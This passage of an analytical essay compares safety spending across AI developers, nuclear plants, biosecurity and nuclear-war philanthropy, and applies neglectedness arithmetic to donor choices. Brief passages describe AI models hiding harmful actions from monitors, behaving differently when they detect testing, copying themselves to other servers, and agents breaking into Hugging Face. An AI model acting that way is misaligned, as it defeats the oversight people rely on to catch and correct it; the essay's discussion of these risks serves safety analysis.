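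Even then, $15 billion would cover only 1.5 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. The main benefit would be monitoring, which depends on whether rivals could inspect one another as utilities do.

| What supports the system in nuclear power | The position in frontier AI |
|---|---|
| The NRC can close a plant | The EU can withdraw a model from its market, but American developers need no federal licence to train or sell one |
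| 95 reactors share the bill | About five large developers could share it |
| Most utilities did not compete for customers when they founded INPO | Developers compete for the same customers and researchers |
| Unplanned shutdowns and similar measures reveal poor operation early | Developers have no agreed equivalent |
| The insurer employs engineers who know the plants | Some insurers have sought to exclude AI from ordinary policies |

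Competition may be the hardest obstacle to peer inspection among AI companies. An engineer from one utility could spend two weeks in another's control room without learning anything that would take away its customers, but an OpenAI engineer visiting Anthropic for that long might learn how to train a better model. Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators are suspicious of rivals who meet to agree on how fast to release products.

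AI developers have taken small steps toward peer inspection. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices, but it doesn't inspect or grade its members. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's released models. These tests were useful, but testing a finished model reveals little about how a company protects its model weights or supervises the agents it uses internally. The break-ins of 2026 involved internal tests.

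The oil industry has tried to copy INPO. After Deepwater Horizon, the presidential commission recommended a similar safety institute, independent of the industry's lobbying. It warned that oil companies compete more than nuclear utilities do and have more secrets to protect. The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main trade association. AI developers under pressure to regulate themselves might also put their safety body inside a trade association.

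An AI regulator that could suspend a model would have more financial leverage than the NRC. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $180 million a day, so a one-week suspension of all its models could cost it nearly $1.3 billion in sales, more than the central estimate of its annual safety budget. But the regulator would have to know when to suspend a model, and no test of whether a model will stay within its instructions is as reliable as an NRC inspector's check that a valve closes.

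## The three industries' spending on one scale

American nuclear operators together spend roughly four times as much on safety as Anthropic does, but almost none of that spending reduces the risk of harm to a large share of humanity. The table covers only companies' own spending, not government purchases or charitable grants.

| Type of spending | Private spending per year | Year | Who reports it | What makes the firm pay | How much plausibly bears on catastrophic risk |
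|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety (Anthropic only) | About $1 billion ($0.5 billion to $2.7 billion) | 2026 | Anthropic reports the share of compute and its accounts; staff costs are a guess | Customers, and some concern about catastrophe | Perhaps half, plus filters against biological weapons |
| Vaccine platforms | | | | Products with regular customers, and government orders | Some, if the platform adapts quickly to a new virus |
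| Diagnostics | | | | Emergency sales, and government contracts between emergencies | Some, if factories stay ready |
| DNA synthesis screening | | | | Reputation, and buyers who need a compliant supplier | Most |
| Nuclear plant safety (United States) | About $4.3 billion ($2.2 billion to $8.7 billion) | 2023 | The Nuclear Energy Institute reports costs; the safety share is a guess | The licence, lost output and pressure from other operators | Almost none |

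The blank cells are in rows where the known figures measure something other than safety or preparedness spending. Moderna's research budget, for example, covers cancer products as well as vaccines, and Abbott's income from Covid tests measures sales. The cost of DNA screening depends on how many orders companies check and how many they flag, which they don't publish, but it is probably small. If each of the roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA employed one reviewer at $150,000 a year, they would spend $30 million a year in total.

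### Total dollars

The nuclear industry spends the most in total, but that comparison sets a national industry against a single company. At the average of $46 million per reactor, Constellation alone would spend about $920 million a year on safety, nearly the same as Anthropic.

The AI total would also be larger if it included the other developers. If OpenAI devoted the same share of its compute to safety as Anthropic does, the two companies would together spend at least $3 billion a year on safety, which is within the range for nuclear power.

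Nuclear power's lead may not last. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic's safety budget tripled every year, it would pass nuclear power's $4.3 billion in about a year and a half.

### Share of revenue

Dividing by revenue allows for the difference in size. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, safety compute plus safety staff, divided by revenue, gives

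($356 million + $135 million to $265 million) ÷ $16.29 billion = 3.0 to 3.8 percent

For American reactors, the same calculation with the megawatt-hours they produced in 2023 and an assumed price of $40 each gives

$4.3 billion ÷ (770 million × $40) = 14 percent

As a share of revenue, which puts an industry and a company on equal terms, nuclear operators spend about four times as much on safety as Anthropic. The estimates are uncertain enough that there may be no gap, since the low estimate for nuclear power is 7 percent of revenue and the high estimate for Anthropic is 8 percent.

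Share of revenue is a poor measure of safety spending at a company growing as fast as Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure and had nearly $4.6 billion in revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. If 4 percent of that spending went to safety research, the cost was about $290 million, or 6.4 percent of revenue. In the first half of 2026, the same 4 percent would have been only 2.2 percent of revenue. Annualized safety spending would have more than doubled, but someone tracking its share of revenue would conclude that Anthropic had cut its safety effort by two-thirds.

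If the price of electricity doubled, nuclear operators' safety spending would fall from 14 to 7 percent of revenue, even if every plant kept the same guards and equipment.

Costs are a steadier denominator. Anthropic's safety compute would have been 2.3 percent of its $12.65 billion of operating expenses in 2025 and was 2.1 percent in the first half of 2026. Adding staff brings the 2026 figure to between 3 and 4 percent. The comparable figure for nuclear power is about 18 percent of the cost of generating electricity. Anthropic's share still depends on how expenses are counted. Before the prospectus appeared, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate the company's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, which would have made safety compute 3 percent of the total. That estimate started from a projected loss before depreciation, which may explain part of the difference between the two totals.

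### Dollars aimed at the worst outcomes

The ranking reverses if only work on catastrophic risk counts. Assuming that half of Anthropic's spending on safety research and staff goes to such risks, that half comes to about $500 million a year. The filters against biological weapons add $120 million to $240 million, for a total of roughly $600 million to $750 million.

Nuclear operators fall from first place to last because reactor accidents are not catastrophic risks in this sense. Although they spend billions, they rank below DNA screening, which is probably the cheapest item in the table.

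Vaccine platforms could rank almost anywhere, depending on how much of their research counts as pandemic preparedness. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Moderna spends about $2.3 billion a year on research. If 30 percent of that improved the world's ability to respond to a severe pandemic, Moderna alone would match Anthropic, but at 1 percent its contribution would be $23 million.

This measure is the most relevant to the risks in question, but it is also the easiest to manipulate, because somebody has to decide what counts. If a $400 billion accident is considered bad enough to include, nuclear power ranks first again.

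### Plant safety and nuclear war

The operators' $4.3 billion is spending on reactor safety and doesn't address the risk of nuclear war, which has different causes. A reactor accident begins when equipment fails, workers make mistakes or a flood cuts the power to the cooling pumps. A war begins when a government decides to use its weapons, perhaps because it misreads a warning or expects its enemy to strike first. Safety equipment such as a spare generator does nothing to prevent that decision.

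A nuclear operator also has no reason to pay for preventing a war. Households don't choose an electricity company for its work on arms control, and an operator has almost no influence over whether governments fire missiles. The regulator can close a plant because a valve is faulty, but not because diplomacy has failed. The Price-Anderson Act also excludes damage from acts of war, so the shared liability that makes operators watch one another doesn't apply to that damage.

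No company has a strong commercial reason to fund the prevention of nuclear war, even though every company would lose heavily in one. A company that paid for better crisis communication would bear the whole cost, while the benefit would go to everyone else, including its competitors.

Plant security overlaps slightly with preventing war. Guards and careful records make it harder to steal nuclear material, and fighting around a power station can cause an accident, as many people have feared at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. But American power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, so a thief would still need an enrichment plant to reach the level of about 90 percent that weapons usually need.

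### What philanthropy spends on preventing nuclear war

Governments spend far more on nuclear weapons than anybody spends on reducing the danger from them. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) cites a figure of $63.4 billion a year for the United States, which mainly pays for nuclear forces. People who believe deterrence keeps the peace would count this as prevention, while others think large arsenals are the problem.

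Charitable foundations pay for work that governments neglect or can't easily do, such as independent research and unofficial talks between rival countries' experts. Toma put this funding at about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from the MacArthur Foundation, one of the two largest donors. MacArthur announced in 2021 that it would leave the field after a final $30 million of grants. Without its $15 million a year, about $32 million would remain, which is consistent with the commonly quoted fall from about $50 million to about $30 million a year.

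Toma expected a smaller fall, to $42 million, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, planned to give about $10 million a year. FTX collapsed later that year, removing money that donors had expected to fill the gap.

Estimates of the starting figure vary. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* gives two totals for the field before MacArthur left: $51.9 million in 2018, from an index of peace and security grants, and $81 million, from the evaluation firm ORS Impact. A forecasting site question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, gives $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021.

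By that last count, funding had already fallen by two-thirds while MacArthur was still making grants. Totals probably vary from year to year partly because foundations record all of a multi-year grant in the year they award it. The $50 million and $30 million figures are a reasonable guide to the size of the field, but the drop between them doesn't precisely measure the effect of MacArthur's departure.

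The most recent figures cover individual funders. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the other large donor, launched a consortium with Longview and two other funders to give away $10.2 million over two years (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). That is about a third of what MacArthur used to give each year, and the funders might have spent some of it on nuclear risk anyway.

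The consortium awarded its first $5.44 million in January 2026, to 12 of nearly 500 applicants, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). One grant of $600,000 went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how inspectors could verify the ban on nuclear weapons in space. Another, of $440,000, supports communication channels that rival nuclear powers could use in a crisis. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the proposals the funders considered promising added up to more than $68 million, so the consortium funded about 8 percent of that amount.

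On the same day, Carnegie announced $8.2 million of its own nuclear grants in *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). Some of this money may also be in the consortium's total, so adding the two could count it twice. Founders Pledge, a smaller member of the consortium, granted about $1.7 million from its catastrophic risks fund in 2025 for work on AI and biology as well as nuclear weapons, according to its *2025 Impact Report*.

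The field was shrinking long before MacArthur left. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of 75 foundations that made grants in international security in 1984 and 25 in 1994, after the Cold War had ended. It also reports that MacArthur's board had stopped believing it could achieve its main goal of halting production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating existing stocks by 2025. Persbo and Seyle work for PAX sapiens, one of the consortium's funders, and want more money for the field, but they concede that it was slow to adapt when donors asked for evidence of results.

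This philanthropy totals $30 million a year, about as much as American operators spend on plant safety in two and a half days. The label "nuclear" can mislead in philanthropy too. In May 2026 The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) announced a Global Coalition for Nuclear Philanthropy to build more nuclear power stations. Founders Pledge belongs to both this coalition and the group of funders working to prevent nuclear war, so a careless count could include its support for new reactors as money for preventing war.

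### Ordinary vaccines and the next pandemic

Vaccine makers' revenue is also a poor measure of their investment in preventing the next pandemic. Merck's human papillomavirus vaccine brought in about $8.6 billion in 2024, roughly 1,100 times the $7.7 million a year that Vu and colleagues expected from vaccines against all nine epidemic diseases in their study.

However, ordinary vaccines are more closely connected to pandemics than power stations are to nuclear war, because a company can reuse a platform such as mRNA against a new virus. The strength of the connection depends on how the vaccine is made. Merck grows the protein for its papillomavirus vaccine in yeast, and Pfizer makes its pneumococcal vaccine from the sugar coats of bacteria. Both production lines would be much harder to switch to an unknown virus than an mRNA line.

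A sensible estimate would therefore count the part of a company's work it could reuse in an emergency. For an mRNA company, that might include half the factory and very little of a cancer trial, but companies don't break down their published accounts this way.

### Everyday reliability and the worst case in AI

The overlap between everyday and catastrophic safety spending might be much larger in AI than in either of the other industries, because the same model that writes a customer's code could take part in a catastrophe. If Amodei's argument in Semafor is right, and customers want the same kind of control that prevents disasters, it makes little sense to divide the safety budget between the two, since the same spending serves both purposes.

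For example, a company might give an agent a password that opens only one database. This limit on access stops a clumsy agent from deleting another database, and it also stops an agent that is trying to copy itself to another server. As long as the limit has no flaw, it works whatever the agent intends, so its whole cost counts towards both kinds of safety.

Monitoring carries over less well from ordinary accidents to deliberate sabotage. In a hypothetical case, a monitor might catch 99 percent of careless mistakes but only half of the harmful actions that a model tries to disguise, so the same spending would reduce accidents far more than sabotage. Customers would mostly see the drop in accidents and might be very satisfied. There is good reason to expect such a gap, because a model that hides its actions will choose the ones it expects the monitor to miss.

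Testing has a similar weakness. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic told investors its ability to assess a model's safety faces a "significant limitation", because the model may know it is being tested. A model handling a bank's ordinary paperwork has no reason to behave differently than it did in the test, but a chance to escape control might give it one. Good results on everyday work are therefore weaker evidence about the worst case than they appear, and more tests of the same kind would not help much.

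Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic's prospectus mostly presents alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as an ordinary product issue. That may partly be a matter of tone, but a developer that really thought this way would spend on failures that customers report and have less reason to study failures nobody has seen yet.

The total in the AI row depends heavily on how much of Anthropic's safety work counts as protection against the worst case. If all of it counts, including the biological filters, the total is $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion a year. If only the filters count, because their purpose is beyond dispute, it is $120 million to $240 million. Even the lowest figure is several times the rough estimate for DNA screening and at least four times what philanthropies spend on preventing nuclear war.

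## What company budgets imply for neglectedness

Anthropic alone spends about $1 billion a year on safety, while foundations together spend about $30 million a year on preventing nuclear war. A donor who compares the two figures might give to the smaller field, following the usual argument from neglectedness. The strength of that argument is easy to calculate from the two figures, but it is harder to decide how much of a company's own safety budget to count.

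### Why the first dollars usually achieve the most

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* estimates the good that an extra dollar does by multiplying three quantities. Scale is the benefit of solving the whole problem, and solvability is the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase the total already spent, so it is inversely proportional to that total.

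The method works best if doubling a field's money achieves about as much at $10 million as at $1 billion. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, explains why this might be roughly true. Suppose a field contains many separate problems. Some cost $10,000 to solve and others $10 million, each tenfold range of cost contains about the same number of problems, and the expensive ones are no more valuable on average than the cheap ones. If researchers solve the cheap ones first, each range costs ten times as much to finish as the one before but brings about the same benefit. The total benefit V then grows with the logarithm of spending:

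V(R) = k · ln R

The marginal return on spending is k/R, where k stands for the problem's importance and tractability and R is the money already in the field. If k is the same, an extra dollar achieves half as much in a field that already has twice the money.

As an illustration, take two fields of equal importance and tractability, one with $50 million a year and the other with $1 billion. Adding $10 million to each gives

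k · ln(60/50) = 0.182k in the small field

k · ln(1,010/1,000) = 0.00995k in the large field

The $10 million donation achieves about 18 times as much in the small field as in the large one. The multiple is less than 20, the ratio of the two budgets, because the donation uses up some of the small field's best opportunities.

The evidence for the logarithmic formula is suggestive. In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while research spending has grown exponentially, as the formula predicts. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that used the number of leading researchers as a rough measure of progress and found a logarithmic pattern in mature scientific fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. If benefits grew with the square root of spending, the $10 million would achieve only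 about 4 times as much in the small field. AI safety and DNA screening are both young fields, so the factor of 18 may well be too high.

The first dollars spent on a problem sometimes achieve the least. *Against neglectedness* objects that judging problems by their neglectedness fails when progress brings benefits only once everything is in place. A campaign for a law, for example, may achieve nothing until the law passes. DNA screening may be similar, since in IFP's model the risk hardly falls until more than half of suppliers screen their orders. In such cases, a donor might achieve more by joining a campaign that is already halfway to its goal than by starting a new one.

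### How much of a company's spending to count

The case for the small field depends on earlier money having already paid for the best projects in the large one. Company money counts toward this only where it paid for work the donor would otherwise fund. If that was true of a tenth of the large field's $1 billion, the relevant R is $100 million. The extra $10 million then achieves k · ln(110/100), or 0.095k, and the small field's advantage falls from 18 times to about 2. The table shows the result for other shares.

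| Share of the $1 billion that substitutes for the donor's work | Relevant spending | Advantage of the $50 million field |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 billion | 18 times |
| 50% | $500 million | 9 times |
| 25% | $250 million | 5 times |
| 10% | $100 million | 2 times |
| 5% | $50 million | None |

80,000 Hours instead calls work by self-interested groups, or on neighbouring problems, "indirect effort" and usually leaves it out of R. It then lowers the solvability score, because others have already tried many of the promising approaches. A donor can reasonably count company research in R or lower the solvability score, but doing both penalises AI safety twice for the same research.

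Donors have good reason to count company money in full. Developers have the models, the chips and many of the most experienced researchers. Anthropic's staff can test a model while it is still in training, and a method that works can soon reach every customer. A university group with an equally good method first has to persuade a developer to use it. A dollar spent inside a developer may therefore do more than one spent outside, and a donor who ignores company spending will overestimate how much work remains.

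A lot of the money AI companies spend on safety goes to problems that customers notice, and some of the results speed up AI development, as training on human feedback did. A donor who thinks AI is advancing too fast might even consider such work harmful.

Developers also keep some of their methods private. If Anthropic improves its monitoring of agents and doesn't publish the method, xAI's agents are no safer, and a donor who pays for a public version duplicates very little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside scorecard, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. If a catastrophe is most likely to start with a careless developer, much of the danger remains despite Anthropic's spending.

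Finally, a company can't independently assess itself, however much it spends. It can hire excellent testers, but the public can't know whether they would have been free to publish a bad result.

The right share probably ranges from nearly all, for work on making chatbots follow instructions, to nearly none, for outside audits. Nobody has measured it, and the one-tenth above is only an example. Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, made a similar point in a 2023 forum discussion. He thought people focused on AI and biological risks did whole categories of work that the rest of the world did not attempt, with their own curve of diminishing returns.

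### When a donation replaces a company's own money

Crowding out means that outside money replaces spending that would have happened anyway. If a company would have spent $8 million on safety work, but a donor gives $10 million for that work and the company spends its $8 million on something else, the donation adds only $2 million of safety work. This effect is separate from the substitution discount, which concerns money the company has already spent, but the two can occur together. If the relevant R in the large field is $100 million and half of a donation there displaces company money, the small field's advantage rises from about 2 times to nearly 4.

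Training on human feedback is an example of work that donors no longer need to fund. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, as it stopped being a safety topic and became standard practice. A grant in 2016 might have brought the method forward by a year or two, but a similar grant today would mostly save a developer money.

It is less clear whether interpretability is going the same way. In a forum discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one commenter suspected that companies had enough commercial reason to do this research without pressure from people worried about catastrophe. In reply, another compared citations of interpretability papers with ratings of how seriously each company took safety. The test is sensible because a purely commercial motive should affect careless companies as much as careful ones. However, the second commenter called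 the search crude, and it undercounted Anthropic's papers.

Training programmes can subsidise developers too. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, among its successes. MATS reports that 80 percent of its graduates work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. If a charity trains a researcher whom Anthropic then hires, it has paid part of Anthropic's recruitment costs. Funding the training still helps if Anthropic would otherwise have left the post empty or hired someone less able, but it helps less if plenty of good candidates were available.

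Company spending also makes outside work more expensive. Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, now encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries that can attract the best people. If developers' offers double researchers' salaries, a $10 million grant pays for half as many researchers.

However, company spending can make some donations more valuable. *A formalization of negelectness and it's implications* treats money as one of several complementary inputs, so adding to one can do more good when the others are plentiful. As an invented example, suppose that x is what developers spend on internal safety work, y is what outsiders spend on checking it, and the benefit is √(x·y). The value of an extra dollar of checking is ½·√(x/y). If outsiders and developers each spend $10 million, that dollar is worth 50 cents. If developers instead spend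 $1 billion, it is worth $5, because outsiders have much more work to check and improve.

Outside audits and investigations fit this description best. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research helped investigate independently, and few people would have trusted an account from OpenAI alone. Coefficient Giving also paid for Cybench, a test of hacking ability now commonly used in pre-release checks of models. Each developer could have written its own test, but outsiders would then have struggled to compare the results.

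Government agencies need similar help. Founders Pledge says that the American and British testing institutes and the European Union's AI Office depend on outside experts to carry out their basic duties. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge made five grants to improve independent testing and make the institutions that use it harder to dismantle. Developers could easily afford to fund this work, but a regulator that relies on their money will find it harder to criticise them.

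Even audits may not need donors forever. If more states follow Illinois and require developers to buy audits, a charity that pays for them will be covering a cost that rich companies are legally required to bear. It would do better to fund research on what auditors should look for, or to help a new auditing firm stay in business until the legal requirement creates demand for its audits.

### The same test for biosecurity

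A donor who pays to develop a Lassa vaccine is unlikely to displace a company, because any company that tried would expect to lose almost $240 million. The donor would add very little by funding an mRNA cancer treatment, which investors are keen to fund. Research on the shared mRNA method falls in between, because private investors paid for much of it but had little reason to adapt the method to viruses that might never spread.

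Grants for free DNA screening software will add less after October 2027, when the new American policy takes full effect. Until then, many suppliers would go without screening rather than pay for it, so the grants add a good deal. Afterwards, suppliers that sell to scientists with federal grants will need approved software anyway, so free software will partly save them money they would have had to spend. Donors could then concentrate on countries without such a rule, or on small suppliers that might otherwise give up their federally funded customers.

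Government funding can also crowd out company money, but Moderna's need for CEPI's help with its bird flu trial suggests that the cancelled American contracts had mostly not done so. Outside funding like CEPI's may also make it easier for a government to withdraw. If a charity's readiness to provide $54 million made a government 10 percentage points more likely to cancel contracts worth $766 million, the expected loss would be about $77 million, more than the charity gave. The 10-point figure is invented, and there is no sign that CEPI had this effect in 2025. The risk is still a reason for charities to prefer work that governments have never funded, or to make their grants conditional on a government contribution.

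Philanthropic funding for biosecurity is growing quickly from a small base. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by its president, Emily Oehlsen, reports $30 million of biosecurity grants in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. If these grants were the whole field, an extra dollar would now be a fifth as valuable as in 2024 under the 1/R rule. But the American government withdrew billions over roughly the same period, and some of the projects it abandoned were surely good ones, so the field may be no less neglected than before.

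### Is AI safety still neglected?

People who disagree about neglectedness often mean different things by it. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) distinguishes three common definitions. A cause may be neglected because more money would pay for more promising work, because the donor cares about it much more than society does, or because few people and little money go to it. AI safety could stop being neglected on the third definition and still be neglected on the first two.

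In October 2025 Coefficient Giving argued that the field needed more funders, saying that the projects it could recommend to other donors were usually 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last grants of its main donor, Good Ventures. This is partly because Good Ventures can't or won't fund everything. For example, a conservative policy group may be more persuasive with conservative donors, and a group that works on European policy may want European ones.

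Many groups also don't want most of their money to come from one source. If a group will accept no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from another source lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. This is the opposite of crowding out, and it works only while Good Ventures has money to spare.

Coefficient Giving chooses the projects, judges how good they are, and has an interest in attracting more donors, so its 2-to-5 figure is not independent evidence. But the reasoning about policy groups is sound, and it applies even more strongly to company money. A group that campaigns for strict AI laws would lose a lot of credibility if OpenAI paid its salaries.

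Coefficient Giving also compared AI safety with climate change, which received $9 billion to $15 billion from philanthropy in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024. The gap has since narrowed. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the field's donors with best guesses about their giving, which total about $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because donors fund one another. If climate philanthropy had stayed at its 2023 level, it would be five to eight times the 2026 total for AI safety.

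Rockwell (2023), in *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, asked for a public standard for deciding when AI safety (AIS) was no longer neglected. Jackson Wagner proposed a very high one, under which a problem stops being neglected when it resembles climate change or national defence, with governments spending hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of people working on strategy and law. AI safety is far from meeting that standard.

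Wagner also suspected that people who called AI safety "non-neglected" often meant only that it was no longer so neglected that everyone should work on it regardless of their talents. That claim is much easier to defend, and a donor can accept it while still believing that the world spends far too little on it.

Thomas Larsen estimated that at least $200 million went to AI safety in 2022. This included about $50 million from the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, which he thought should count. Leaving out the companies would have lowered the total by about a quarter. The choice matters far more in 2026. If Anthropic and OpenAI devote the same share of their spending to safety, together they spend about $3 billion a year on it, compared with $1.8 billion from the donors in the bulletin.

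Another participant, Linch, compared AI safety with work on the worst biological risks, using rough totals of $300 million a year for AI and $1 billion for biology. For someone who thinks the AI problem is ten times as important and tractable, an extra dollar does equal good in both fields when AI safety receives ten times as much as biology, or $10 billion a year. Linch thought people with a moderate advantage in biology should choose biology once AI safety spending reached about $1 billion.

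AI safety spending has passed $1 billion but not $10 billion. As Linch pointed out, biosecurity spending also changes. If cuts halved spending on the worst biological risks to $500 million, the point of equality would fall to $5 billion, close to what AI safety receives if company money counts in full. A donor who counted only a tenth of the company money would put AI safety at about $2.1 billion and still prefer to fund it.

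One piece of evidence from inside the field conflicts with the 1/R rule. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports that the technical team tripled both its staff and its grants in a year, while its grants achieved about as much per dollar as before. Under the rule, the last dollar should have achieved a third as much. The team was judging its own work, and it may have been spending too little to begin with. But grantmakers can also help create good projects. In one case, a researcher asked for $10,000 of computing power, and after several conversations the team gave $1 million to start something much more ambitious.

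Funders can't spend some of the new money quickly enough. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, another Coefficient Giving employee wrote that each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without one the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The post listed missing projects, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised auditors, which are among the services the companies are least able to provide for themselves.

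Scott, a reader who sometimes makes grants, found this hard to believe and named five organisations that he said could each put another $10 million to good use. The employee replied that some groups were waiting for a review or wanted other donors, and that others could spend more money usefully, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. We would expect to see groups of that last kind once returns have begun to diminish. Donors willing to evaluate groups themselves could fund the ones that are only waiting for a review.

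### Moving money to biosecurity or nuclear security

Suppose AI safety and preventing nuclear war are equally important and tractable. AI safety receives $1.8 billion and preventing nuclear war receives $30 million, so under the 1/R rule an extra dollar is about 60 times as valuable in the nuclear field. The ratio rises to about 160 if the $3 billion of company money is added to the AI safety total, and to about 70 if only a tenth of it is. Most of the gap therefore comes from the growth of AI philanthropy, not from the companies' budgets.

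But the nuclear total leaves out government money, to which the substitution discount should also apply. The United States spends about $63 billion a year on nuclear weapons. If even 1 percent of that pays for work that a donor would otherwise fund, such as making accidental launches less likely, the nuclear field has more than $660 million a year and the ratio of 60 falls below 3. A donor who counts company money for AI but not government money for nuclear security will get the comparison badly wrong.

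Other evidence of unmet need doesn't depend on these totals. The nuclear consortium could pay for only a small fraction of the proposals it found promising, while the largest donor in AI safety has money available but needs people to direct it. Persbo and Seyle, who want more money for nuclear security, could reasonably point to that difference. In DNA security, the expansion that IFP wants might cost only another $40 million a year. Most of the people making these appeals work for organisations that fund these fields, as Coefficient Giving does in AI.

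A small budget can also be a sign that informed people have looked at a problem and decided against funding it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* considers an extreme case in which all donors share the same values and know the same facts. They would move money to wherever it did the most good until every funded cause was equally good at the margin, and the size of a cause's budget would then be no help in deciding where to give. The post concludes that donors should look for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good those causes could do.

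Companies often have reasons not to fund safety work that are unrelated to whether it is effective. A DNA supplier may know that screening orders works but not do it because it can't charge customers for it. The lack of company money for pandemic prevention therefore gives donors little reason to avoid the field. MacArthur's departure from nuclear security is more worrying, because the foundation knew the field well, shared its aims, and had stopped believing it could achieve its main goal there.

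Importance can outweigh even a large difference in spending. If AI safety receives 60 times as much money as nuclear security, a donor who considers AI 100 times as important and tractable as nuclear war should still give to AI safety, but one who puts the multiple at 30 should give to nuclear security. These multiples combine guesses about the chance of each catastrophe, the number of deaths and what money can change, so sensible people could easily differ by a factor of ten.

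The donor could also look for a neglected part of AI safety, as *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* recommends. Suppose outside auditing receives $100 million a year (an invented figure) and could remove a tenth of AI risk. The nuclear field's 1/R advantage over auditing is then only about 3. If the donor considers AI risk 30 times as important as nuclear war, the tenth that auditing could remove is 3 times as important, so the two options are about equal. Using the full factor of 30 would wrongly make auditing look about 10 times better. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, and that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem.

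Tractability can strengthen or weaken the case for funding a neglected problem. 80,000 Hours cites ageing, which causes a large share of the world's ill health but receives little direct research money, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to slow. Coefficient Giving believes AI safety work has become easier because better models give researchers better tools and more people want to do it. Persuading nuclear powers to change their policies may be much harder, although success in even one crisis could be worth more than everything donors have spent.

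One argument for funding AI safety now is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Oehlsen adds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money in two years. For a donor who agrees, giving to AI safety now at a lower return may still be better than getting a higher return too late.

Donors also have to guess what others will do next. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the reasoning of Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens. He suggests that if a charity will receive a lot of money next year, a small donor should consider giving this year, while the charity still needs it. Under the 1/R rule, if funding for AI safety triples, a dollar given beforehand is worth three times as much as one given afterwards.

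A donor who expects Anthropic's employees to fund AI safety might leave it to them and pay for masks or nuclear crisis talks instead. That seems the better choice for someone with no special knowledge of AI, provided the employees do give and don't choose the same causes. Someone who can recognise a good auditor of AI companies has a stronger reason to stay in AI safety, because people with that skill are scarcer than money.
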